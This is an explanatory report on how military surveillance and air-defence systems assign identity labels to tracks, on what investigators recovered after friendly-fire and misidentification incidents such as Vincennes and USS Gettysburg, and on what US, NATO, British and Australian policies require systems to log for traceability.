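# Traceability and explainability of machine-labelled military tracks

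## How a track gets its label

Air defence and surveillance systems follow aircraft, missiles, ships and drones as tracks. A track is a system's running estimate of one object's position and motion, built from successive sensor detections. Each track has a label that gives the object's identity, such as friend or hostile, or its type, such as airliner or missile. Operators once worked out most labels themselves, but software now assigns a growing share of them using fixed rules, probability calculations and machine-learning classifiers. A crew may have only seconds to decide whether to fire based on a label.

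A system turns a radar echo into a labelled track in several steps. Any step can go wrong on its own, and most involve no machine learning. Establishing later why a track carried a given label depends on what the system stored during those steps.

### From detection to track

Labelling starts with a sensor, usually a radar. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators*, Bung Tidblom and Jansson (2021) studied the crews of airborne early-warning aircraft together with the manufacturer Saab. They distinguish plots from tracks, which outsiders tend to confuse. A plot is a single detection, shown as a dot on the display with little information beyond its position. The software that extracts plots has to tell real targets from terrain, waves and birds before any track exists, so anything it discards as clutter gets no label and no log entry.

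A tracker then estimates which plots come from the same object and joins them into a track. The track gives the object's speed, course, past positions and predicted next position. When two aircraft cross, the tracker can attach one aircraft's plots to the other's track. The label stays with the track even if the track now follows a different aircraft.

The system also gives the track a number. On Link 16, the encrypted, jam-resistant radio network over which US and NATO forces exchange tracks, this number has five characters. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000) gives the range as 00001 to 77777, or 0A000 to ZZ777 with letters. The track also has a quality value from 0 to 15. A value of 15 requires a position accurate to better than 50 feet, while 0 marks a track that does not update in real time, typically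 from a unit with no integrated sensor.

Track numbers are not always permanent. Two ships that see the same aircraft may each open a track on it. Link 16 message J7.2 resolves the duplicate by specifying which track to keep and which to drop, according to the catalogue in Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014). Unless the software transfers evidence filed under the dropped number to the surviving one, a search of the log under the surviving number will miss it.

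### Attaching evidence and fusing it

Motion alone rarely shows whose aircraft is being tracked, so the system also uses other sources. The oldest is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio interrogation that a cooperating aircraft's transponder answers. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since the transponder may be broken, switched off or missing. Units on Link 16 also broadcast their own position and identity in encrypted form. The Air Land Sea Application Center counts this among the link's most important benefits because it can prevent fire on friendly forces. Passive receivers pick up radar and radio emissions, and ships transmit their name, type and course over the civilian Automatic Identification System (AIS).

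Each of these has to be assigned to the right track, a decision known as association. If the assignment is wrong, every later step can work perfectly but still use evidence about a different object.

*Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes how Airbus handles association, the matching of sensor reports to tracks, and the steps that follow. The method extends a standard military process already used in reconnaissance aircraft and in naval and ground-based air defence. Software compares the position in an incoming report with the existing tracks and opens a new track if none fits. For many sensors the result is a definite yes or no, but for some the software evaluates several association attempts before deciding. Uncertainty about the match is kept only if the designer has provided for it, for instance by giving an uncertain association its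 own, more cautious table of probabilities.

1. The source makes a declaration, such as "AIS data received".
2. A table that engineers filled in beforehand turns the declaration into likelihoods, one for each kind of object that this source can tell apart.
3. A second table translates those likelihoods into classes common to all sources: own forces, enemy forces and non-aligned, each split into civil and military.
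4. Software compares the sources in pairs and alerts the operator to contradictions, as when one source makes a class very likely and another makes it very unlikely.
5. The software combines all the likelihoods and weights them by the mix of forces that planners expect in the area.
6. A loss table, which sets a cost on each possible mistake, turns the resulting probabilities into a proposed identity, the one with the lowest expected cost.

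The expected mix of forces and the loss table can determine an object's label, although neither contains any observation of the object. Bodenmüller provides separate loss tables, so the software uses different losses when the alert state moves from peace to tension or a track enters a ship's self-defence zone. An aircraft's label can therefore change from neutral to suspect on the same sensor evidence, and a log that holds only sensor data would not record the cause.

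### Identity, type and threat

People often use "classification" for three different outputs: identity (the object's allegiance), object type (what the object is) and threat ranking. Threat ranking orders tracks by how urgently they need attention, and it depends as much on the defender's position as on the object. The Air Land Sea Application Center's example of a Link 16 track shows identity and object type in separate fields: identity friend, platform fighter, specific type FA-18. Further fields give activity (combat air patrol) and nationality (Canada).

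Threat ranking comes after classification and identification. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, divides a naval engagement into 28 functions. Classifying and identifying are numbers 6 and 7, judging a threat's urgency is number 13, and prioritising threats is number 17. Checking the rules of engagement (21) and issuing the order (22) are also separate functions, so a hostile label is not by itself permission to shoot. Giompapa's *Analysis, Modelling and Simulation of an Integrated Multisensor System*, which covers a maritime border system, also separates threat evaluation from identification and classification.

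A track's type, identity and threat ranking do not determine one another. Opposing air forces may fly the same fighter, so a correct type can leave the identity open. A hijacked airliner may become a threat without any change in its type. A hostile bomber on its way home may rank below an unknown aircraft heading straight for the ship. If a neural network outputs "fighter" while the display shows "hostile", some other step supplied the identity, and an inquiry that examines only the network will miss that step.

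For identity there is an agreed vocabulary. NATO (2005) set out the identities for exchanging tactical information in a standard, STANAG 1241, which has since gone through a new edition. Bodenmüller's loss table uses six of them:

| Identity | Plain meaning |
|---|---|
| Unknown | Someone or something has evaluated the track, and the evidence supports no other identity |
| Assumed friend | Probably friendly, from behaviour or origin, without proof |
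| Friend | Belongs to own or allied forces |
| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes own forces |
| Suspect | Possibly hostile, from behaviour, origin or other characteristics |
| Hostile | Belongs to an opposing force, or acts as one |

Military symbol sets also have "pending", for a track that nobody has evaluated yet, and older records may show "unknown assumed enemy" where Link 16 uses "suspect". These labels combine allegiance with certainty. Friend and assumed friend differ mainly in how sure the system or the operator is, and the same is roughly true of hostile and suspect. A change from suspect to hostile may mean that new evidence arrived, or only that somebody applied a different threshold to the old evidence.

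### Where rules, probabilities and learned classifiers come in

Fixed rules work on values that are already well-defined, such as speed, height, distance from an airway or an IFF code. The rules are easy to state, but they may depend on a lookup table that few people have read. When Bodenmüller's system has no intelligence database on board, it reads a ship's country of registration from three digits of its AIS number and looks up that country's allegiance in a list. Rules also check whether AIS data is plausible, because anyone can fake it, and the operator can then discard the data or declare the ship a spoofer. Bodenmüller also recommends rules for cases where the loss table leaves the choice of identity ambiguous.

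Probability calculations use the sources' declarations and the tables that give each declaration its weight. A radar that detects moving ground vehicles may report a vehicle class with a probability, and Bodenmüller's software then spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. If the radar sends no probability, the software substitutes a value from experience or analysis. Reported and substituted values look the same in the calculation, so the record needs to mark which kind was used.

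Learned classifiers work more directly from the raw signal. The Airbus system runs a neural network, alongside model-based recognition, on images from daylight and infrared cameras. The network outputs a probability for each platform type. These probabilities go directly into the fusion, replacing the table of likelihoods in step 2, which engineers would otherwise have set and could look up.

*A Survey on Detection, Classification, and Tracking of Aerial Threats using Radar* (Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual inputs for radar. One is radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar waves. An experiment in the survey used it to classify six types of drone, measured at 15 and 25 GHz. Another is the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by the object's motion. It equals 2v cos α / λ, where v is the object's speed, α the angle between its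 course and the radar's line of sight, and λ the wavelength. Rotors and other moving parts add small shifts, called micro-Doppler, which help tell a small drone from a bird when both reflect about as much.

Viewing angle affects both main inputs. Radar cross-section varies with the angle of illumination, and an aircraft crossing at right angles to the line of sight produces almost no Doppler shift, however fast it flies. A classifier can therefore receive quite different values for the same aircraft a minute apart, so a stored score means little without a record of the viewing geometry at that moment.

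Emissions can narrow the type further, since particular aircraft carry particular radars. In *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, Peri reports work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that combined emission data with non-cooperative target recognition, which needs no reply from the aircraft. The aim was to declare an aircraft's type with more confidence.

### Who can change a label, and how it reaches others

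The fusion software produces a proposed label. On the aircraft that Bung Tidblom and Jansson studied, the surveillance operator manages the sensors and, on some missions, identifies targets. A label on a screen may therefore come from the unit's own software, its operator, or someone on another ship.

When several units hold the same track, reporting responsibility and correlation algorithms determine which unit reports its location on the network, according to a manual of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. On Link 16, that unit reports an aircraft in a J3.2 air track message. Northrop Grumman's catalogue lists J7.0 for changing an identity or reporting that two units disagree about one, J7.5 for IFF data, and J7.7 for linking two or more track numbers that seem to belong to one contact. A fighter may also start the process by detecting a target on its own radar and reporting it to the controlling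 unit, which tries to match the report with tracks it already holds and opens a new one if it cannot. The label that a third unit sees therefore depends on other people's matching decisions.

Units send a label with very little of the reasoning behind it. A Link 16 time slot lasts 1/128 of a second and carries 3, 6 or 12 words of 70 bits, so 840 bits at most. Bodenmüller objects that links of this kind pass only the final result, so the receiving unit cannot judge its basis. He would rather have units exchange the likelihoods themselves, or short references to sets of likelihoods that they agreed on beforehand. Wood, Garza and colleagues (2022) warn in *Common Message Sets Across Data Links* that track data may also lose most of its properties when it moves from its original link to another network. The receiving ship's log may then hold little more than a label, a sender and a time, while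 the evidence is in another unit's log, possibly under another track number.

### Traceability and explanation

Traceability is the ability to follow a label back to the data, software version, settings and human actions that produced it. An explanation shows which evidence led a classifier to the label, and how strongly. A system can have either without the other.

Suppose track 04127 is labelled "fighter" because a neural network gave a camera image a score of 0.91 for that type. The system stored the image, the network's version and settings, and the name of the operator who accepted the label. A year later, an engineer runs the image through the same version and gets 0.91 again. The label is fully traceable but has no explanation, because nobody can tell whether the network responded to the wings or to a smear on the lens.

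Suppose a rule-based system marks the track as suspect and displays its reasons: no IFF reply, outside the airway, descending. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the classifier computed, because the rules tested exactly those conditions. But the system overwrites its data every ten minutes and keeps no copy of the rules, so nobody can check the next morning whether the interrogator was pointing at this aircraft or at its neighbour.

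If a budget covers only traceability or explainability, traceability is more useful after the engagement. An engineer who has the inputs and the software can still try to work out an explanation later, but an explanation can't be used to recover inputs that the system discarded. During the engagement, explainability is more useful because the person at the console has no time to trace anything.

### Who reads the log

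The operator has only seconds to read the explanation of a label, while other tracks also need attention. A short explanation helps by giving the evidence that counts most, any source that disagrees, and whether the label came from this ship or over the data link.

An engineer who investigates a fault days or months later wants to reproduce it. That requires the raw inputs, the probability and loss tables in use at the time, and the exact software version. The engineer needs these for hundreds of ordinary tracks as well as the one that went wrong, because a classifier's error rate cannot be estimated from a single case.

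The investigator arrives after an incident and may not trust either of the other two. He or she needs synchronized clocks across units, a history of every track number, proof that nobody has altered the entries, and a record of what the operator's screen showed, which may differ from what the computer held at that moment.

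## What investigators recovered from misidentified tracks

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter. Their captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats.

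Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The report is unusually useful to anyone designing a log because the ship's computers recorded the flight in detail, and much of what the crew remembered conflicts with that recording.

Aegis, the ship's combat system, tracked and displayed the aircraft without using a learned classifier. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that identifying an aircraft's type was still a matter for human judgment. Aegis applied some fixed rules, including one that relabelled tracks at very high altitude as assumed enemy if they flew at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The Airbus, at under 400 knots, was too slow to trigger this rule.

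### What the tapes contained

Two days after the shootdown, a courier took the ship's magnetic tapes to the Naval Surface Warfare Center at Dahlgren, Virginia. Engineers copied everything except a small part of one non-critical tape. From the copies they rebuilt the aircraft's position, height and speed second by second, along with the IFF replies tied to its track and the messages sent over Link 11, an older data link. For most consoles, they could also see the operator's selected track and button presses. One man repeatedly pressed the button for a missile-guidance radar without effect, because the officer responsible had not finished the authorisation sequence.

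The tapes showed clearly that Flight 655 climbed steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, stayed inside its air corridor and sent the same civilian IFF code, 6760, throughout. Crew members of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, also reported a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, but investigators had no tapes from Sides to compare with their statements.

The gaps in the evidence concerned events closer to the decision. Engineers could not extract data from the display system, so nobody could establish what the captain, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer did at their consoles. A 19-channel recorder captured the radio circuits, but the list of recorded circuits omits internal circuits 15 and 16, which operators used to report an F-14 and then its descent. The inquiry depended on memory for those reports, and it had to estimate when some of the events took place.

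### An IFF reply from the airfield

The airliner had a threatening label before the F-14 identification was accepted. At 06:47 GMT, as it left the coast, an operator identified it as "unknown assumed enemy". A standing instruction gave that label to every track originating in Iran. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, later undertook to correct the instruction.

The F-14 identification came from a separate device, the identification supervisor's control box, which displayed IFF replies from a chosen stretch of range called the range gate. When he selected the new track near the runway, the gate was over the airfield, and it would not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. He kept the track selected for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew towards the ship and the gate stayed near Bandar Abbas. The box then showed a reply in Mode II, a military IFF mode, with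 code 1100. US intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s, and he announced an F-14.

A ship at that distance might not normally pick up radio signals from an aircraft parked on the ground. But that morning, layers of air close to the sea were trapping radio waves and carrying them much farther than usual, an effect called ducting.

The evidence for this account is good but incomplete. The tapes document how long the supervisor kept the track selected, and the radar data confirm the ducting. But the ship's main system never held a Mode II reply for Flight 655, because replies on the control box did not always become attached to a track. Several operators remembered seeing code 1100, and investigators inferred that a military aircraft at the airfield had sent it, perhaps a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14. Crowe's endorsement in the U.S. Department of Defense report treats this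 as a possibility. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history written for the Navy, names an F-14 on the ground as the most likely source. If the box had stored each reply with the position of its range gate, an engineer could have seen at once whether that position matched the airliner's.

Accounts also differ on who first mentioned an F-14. Several people in the ship's combat information center, the room from which the crew fought the ship, thought they heard it from the signals-intelligence team. The team denied making the report. Fogarty thought the team probably had made it, while Crist gave more weight to the denial and to the supervisor's account. Nobody could play back the circuit to check.

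The label then spread quickly. An operator typed "F-14" as a tag beside the track on the large display. The captain's adviser reported an inbound F-14 to the task force commander, who agreed to an engagement but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. The commander had no usable live data link to check the report against. People who heard the identification repeated may have thought it came from several sources when it came from one or two.

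Evidence against the label was communicated less effectively. One officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The commander of Sides judged the contact to be no threat but, according to Cox, kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that Vincennes had better information. The identification supervisor had also searched an airline timetable without finding a match. Flight 655 was 27 minutes late, and Cox adds that poor light and a time-zone difference made the schedule harder to use. The failed search influenced the label as much as a sensor reading might have, but the tapes contained no record of it.

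### A descent that never happened

The large display could show a track's course and speed but not its current altitude, so the captain relied on the altitudes that others called out. These were correct until 06:53:45, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that it was descending. The captain turned the firing key at 06:54:05.

| Moment | Height in the ship's system | What a crew member recalled |
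|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles from the ship | 8,400 feet, climbing | 12,000 feet, the highest he saw |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| Around the order to fire | 12,000 feet, climbing at 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots |
| Missile launch, 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Several witnesses remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The inquiry traced the air controller supervisor's memory to the airliner's height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the airliner was falling towards the sea. He had remembered a real number but placed it at the wrong moment. The ship's report, sent later that day, also put the aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. Without the tapes, investigators would have begun with a false written account that several sincere witnesses supported.

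It is harder to establish why the coordinator reported a descent. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out ranges, which were falling, and that listeners took them for altitudes. The coordinator might also have confused range and altitude on his console. Navy medical specialists proposed that he had accepted that the aircraft was an F-14 and then unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. They called this "scenario fulfillment". Crowe found the reported descent the most puzzling mistake of all, and wrote that the investigation had not satisfactorily reconciled the reports with the data.

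Cox offers a different explanation, based on a change of track number. Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474. Sides reported it as 4131, and the software on Vincennes matched the two tracks as the same aircraft and kept 4131. According to Cox, the captain then asked about 4474. By that time the number belonged to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so the answer he received accurately described that jet rather than the airliner.

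The timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense report gives this some support. At 06:51 the British warship Manchester transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly aircraft 100 to 120 miles to the south-east. In the following minute an operator on Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft's speed was 448 knots. Vincennes later reported a speed of 445 knots, which is close to that figure, whereas the airliner was flying at about 380 knots.

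Fogarty concluded that no track mix-up occurred, but he established only that no second object carried the number 4131. Someone could still have asked for 4474 after that number had passed to another aircraft. However, Cox cites no recording of the captain's question, and the tapes do not show that the operator who selected 4474 answered the captain. Cox's account fits the recorded speeds better than a simple confusion of range and height does, but it remains a reconstruction. A recording of the internal circuits, matched to the history of each track number, could have confirmed or refuted it.

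### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down an American and a British aircraft in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. A Patriot radar also tracked another American fighter by mistake, and the fighter's pilot bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined the Patriot system's performance. The full report is classified, but the board released a summary. According to SpaceNews, the board thought the batteries had operated with too much autonomy and their crews should have had a larger part in choosing targets. It also criticised the poor performance of the identification equipment and the inability to combine Patriot radar data with data from other battlefield sensors.

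Neither of those findings concerns a learned classifier, and neither identifies the rule or threshold that produced a particular label. An engineer who knows that a battery had too much autonomy still does not know which speed, height or flight path led the software to treat a friendly aircraft as a target. The crew may not have known either. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons. An operator can remember an icon accurately without knowing which measurements produced it.

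A battery can store only the data it receives. If another radar had evidence that an aircraft was friendly but the battery never received it, even a complete copy of the battery's files would make the hostile label look better supported than it was.

People had known of the identification problem for years. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former chief of operational testing, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests had found communications problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s. An Army briefing quoted in the same article concluded that there were "too many points of failure". The board, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, said it was puzzled that the deficiency had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. A log of the final engagement would not contain this history,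 so an inquiry also needs test reports and records of unresolved faults. Without them, it may treat a known weakness as one crew's bad luck.

Some uncertainty remained even about the intended engagements. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claimed nine successful intercepts in nine attempts. According to MIT Technology Review, the board credited the Patriot with intercepting eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth.

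### USS Gettysburg in 2024

In 1988 the main system on Vincennes had good data on the airliner, but the crew passed on different information. The Navy's problem in the Red Sea was almost the reverse. Parts of the identification equipment on the cruiser Gettysburg were failing, and the people on watch did not know it.

Late on 21 December 2024 GMT, already 22 December local time, Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of the first jet ejected before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) drew the following sequence from its 152 pages:

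- At around 5 p.m. the carrier group launched planned strikes in Yemen. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., Link 16 was down.
- As aircraft returned from the mission, some communications went unacknowledged. Observers on Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.
- Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. the ship fired on the two jets. It also targeted a third but did not fire on it.
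- At 11:25 the carrier group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on what the ship had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile. A voice on the radio then called, "Stop shooting at us."
- For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire.

The IFF system had been failing intermittently. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes passages from the investigation that describe old replies staying on the display and replies in Mode 5, a secure military mode, failing to appear. Some replies also failed to match tracks from the network ships use to combine their radar data. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks, and the investigation lists a fault in its position and identity broadcasts. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears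 a Crown* explains that an F/A-18F sends these broadcasts automatically. The jets could therefore have been transmitting correctly while the ship failed to display their position and identity.

Other sensors were also limited. Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. An early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble.

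The watch changed while the jets were on their way back. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the incoming operators did not know about the IFF malfunction and saw the returning jets as unknown contacts. An aircraft that doesn't reply looks suspicious to operators who believe IFF is working, but the missing reply means very little if they know it isn't. If the log stores only "no IFF reply", an investigator who reads it later cannot tell whether the operators knew about the malfunction.

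Air Force Times says that the crew tagged the two jets as "unknown", while The War Zone says that the ship identified the first as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Both can be true, since "unknown" is an identity and "missile" is an object type. But the published accounts do not explain which reading, operator or rule led to the missile label. They mention no learned classifier, and the faults they describe were in sensors, links, software and the way people worked together.

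Official accounts differ on how much blame they assign to the equipment. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists insufficient joint training, weak "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group as contributing causes, but does not mention IFF or Link 16. The investigation, as quoted by The War Zone, includes the defective equipment among the circumstances but concludes that the captain's decision was wrong, given all the information available to him. A Navy officer told the same outlet that the IFF software problem was not confined to Gettysburg or cruisers.

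These explanations are compatible, because a faulty system can hide evidence that an aircraft is friendly, and a well-informed watch can allow for the fault and look for that evidence elsewhere. To judge how far this crew could have done so, an investigator would need to know what each person had been told about the faults and which friendly indications each person's console showed. The Navy redacted many of the conclusions, so outsiders cannot trace the investigation's reasoning on this point.

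### Three F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026

The most recent case, the loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, has by far the least public documentation. There appears to be no published track history or data extraction comparable with the one from Vincennes. Without one, outsiders cannot establish what label each aircraft was given, who or what assigned it, whether IFF and the data links were working, or whether a learned classifier contributed. The public record therefore provides no evidence for or against machine-learned labelling.

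### What a log must answer

A log that could have settled the open points in these cases would answer the following questions about every track:

1. What identity and object type did the track have at each moment, and did a rule, a learned classifier, an operator or another unit assign them?
2. Which standing instruction or default applied, such as the order that made every track from Iran an assumed enemy?
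3. Which IFF replies arrived, from what position, and to which track did the software or an operator attach them?
4. When no reply arrived, was the interrogator working and directed at this aircraft?
5. Which numbers has the track had, and which object held each of those numbers at each moment?
6. Which rule, threshold and software version produced an automatic label, and which measured values satisfied it?
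7. What did each console display, including the captain's, and what did its user select or press?
8. What did people report by voice, over which circuit and at what time?
9. When several people or units repeated a label, did they have separate evidence, or had they all heard the same report?
10. Who proposed a different label, and did that reach the person deciding whether to fire?
11. Which sensors, links and identification systems were degraded, and had the people on watch been told?
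12. What relevant evidence did other units hold, under which track number, and did it ever reach this one?
13. At what point could a person have stopped the engagement, and what did that person know by then?

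## What policies and standards require to be recorded

The main American, British, Australian and NATO policies on military AI all call for systems that people can understand and check, but none lists what a system must store when it labels a track. Some bind the ministry that issued them, while others are political commitments or optional advice. A contractor usually has to meet a policy's terms only if its contract repeats them.

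### The American directive on weapons

The most important binding text is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which applies to every part of the department. Designers must use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree "appropriate" to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.

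This wording requires people to be able to explain the technology, but it does not require the system to give a reason for each label. Engineers who could describe how they trained and tested a neural network could reasonably claim to comply, even if nobody could establish why the network had labelled a particular aircraft a missile.

The directive also makes the department's five AI principles of 2020 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) binding for weapons. Under the traceable principle, relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and its "operational methods". The principle also mentions auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, which mainly concern development. It covers tracing a single label only if "operational methods" is read broadly.

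Other paragraphs come closer to a duty to record:

- The operator's display must give transparent feedback on the system's status. On Gettysburg, a warning of that kind could have alerted the watch to the failing IFF system.
- After initial operational testing, the programme must collect system data as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs. It must also test later changes to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features.
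- The same director sets standards for collecting data once a weapon is in use.
- The military services must arrange monitoring to notice when a change in the design or the surroundings calls for new tests.

Data collection is required, but the testing director decides what data to collect. A sample of tracks large enough for testing may not include the one an investigator needs.

### What the directive leaves out

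Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if software helps to track, identify or prioritise targets but an operator selects which ones to engage. The directive therefore covers a cruiser's combat system with a learned classifier, even though a person decides whether to fire.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, but an unarmed early-warning aircraft can label a track and send the label over Link 16 to a ship that fires on it. The directive covers the ship's combat system but apparently not the aircraft's classifier. A lawyer could argue that the incoming label is one of the ship's data sources and so must be auditable, but the text does not settle this. A buyer who wants the aircraft's evidence should require it in the aircraft's own contract.

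Many air-defence systems are also exempt from the directive's strictest check, in which senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The officials check for consistency with the AI principles and, before fielding, for a monitoring regime that can detect changes in data inputs. The exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that an operator supervises while they defend a ship or base against sudden or massed attacks by missiles, aircraft and other equipment. The design duties still apply to these weapons, and the department must document why it did not require a review, but no senior official outside the programme has to look at how the system records its labels.

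### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The 2023 text was still in effect in May, according to Lyngaas's CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The 90 days ended on 3 September. A contract that cites the directive should therefore name the January 2023 edition and state what happens if a later one changes the wording on auditing and explanation.

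The memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the previous administration's order on AI in national security, along with its associated guidance. A programme that took its record-keeping terms from those documents needs a new basis for those terms.

The White House memorandum does not mention traceability, explanation or logs. Its technical aims are reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. Controllability includes the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes, which would be difficult without some kind of log, but the definition does not specify what to record. More detailed duties may come from two documents that the memorandum ordered: a governance policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and standard testing methods. A classified annex may add others.

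Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that an earlier Pentagon order on AI contracts, which required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, implied that the department was reassessing its previous restraints. The order did not repeal the traceable principle, but a programme manager would be unwise to assume that every guideline from before 2026 still has support.

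MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a US instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that specifies what development teams must record when they use AI to write software. They must record the models, versions and significant datasets that they used to generate or test the software, and include this record in an evidence package that resembles a software bill of materials, the list of components in a program. People must also review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

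If an AI tool wrote faulty code in a tracker, this record would help an engineer identify the tool and its version. But the rule covers software development, and does not require the finished tracker to record anything when it labels an aircraft.

### The toolkit, and how programmes follow the guidance

The department's responsible AI toolkit comes much closer to specifying what a log should contain. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* sets out the toolkit's questions for the development and purchasing stage. These cover whether the system automatically includes the explanation for its decision in its report or output, and whether the team plans to use a traceability matrix, a table that links each version of a model to its test results. The team should also consider whether it will document where data came from, who collected and labelled it, and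 how it was later changed.

Several questions concern whether the contract provides access to the data pipeline, avoids proprietary formats, allows the model to be audited and specifies who is accountable if a supplier's system fails. These terms are hard to add later. A navy that cannot read a supplier's log format has to rely on that supplier to investigate its own product.

Because these are all questions, a team can answer "no" and continue. A buyer who wants an explanation stored with every label has to require it in the contract.

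In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, published a review of ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. GAO surveyed one official from each project, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports the results. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six responsible AI tenets, set out in a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor the project after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets were in a memo and were "not a department instruction".

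Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole department, and Czyz pointed out that some were at an early stage. The answers also depend on how each official interpreted "aligned". Even so, clearly not every project wrote the guidance into its requirements, and a logging feature missing from the requirements is unlikely to be funded or tested.

### NATO, Britain and the 2023 declaration

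NATO adopted six principles for the military use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. Under one of them, "explainability and traceability", AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, with the help of review methods, sources and procedures. NATO or its members may check this through verification and validation. The principle is a political commitment that each country has to turn into its own rules.

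Britain has done so in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. The first part is a directive to the ministry's own staff, so its requirements are binding inside British defence. It implements five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. One of them, "understanding", requires that relevant people appropriately understand both a system and its outputs, and that designers build in ways to achieve this.

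The British wording is more useful for track labels than the American principle because it mentions outputs. A label is an output, and a description of the training process does not explain a particular label. But the word "appropriately" leaves each programme to decide how much an operator or investigator needs to know.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree that the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind military AI should be transparent to, and auditable by, their defence personnel. The American principle of 2020 contains almost the same list, so the agreement between the two texts is weak evidence that many governments reached this view independently. Like that principle, the declaration is unspecific about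 individual decisions.

### Australia's trial on a command system

The Australian method is advisory. It came out of a workshop and does not represent the government's views. One of its five parts, traceability, concerns how people record what an AI system does. In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) used the method to assess an imagined tactical command system based on Allied IMPACT, a research system from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. One operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles with Allied IMPACT in a 2018 exercise.

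Two parts of Allied IMPACT could record decisions. The Provenance module recorded how data changed, which activities changed it, and which people or software were responsible. DARRT captured events during trials, and observers could bookmark moments when an operator had trouble so that developers could return to them.

Gaetjens and colleagues thought the two together might meet a requirement to record and explain decisions, but someone would first have to check whether they stored the right information. DARRT was designed for trials and would need changes before operational use. For legal purposes, the record also had to be in a form people could interpret.

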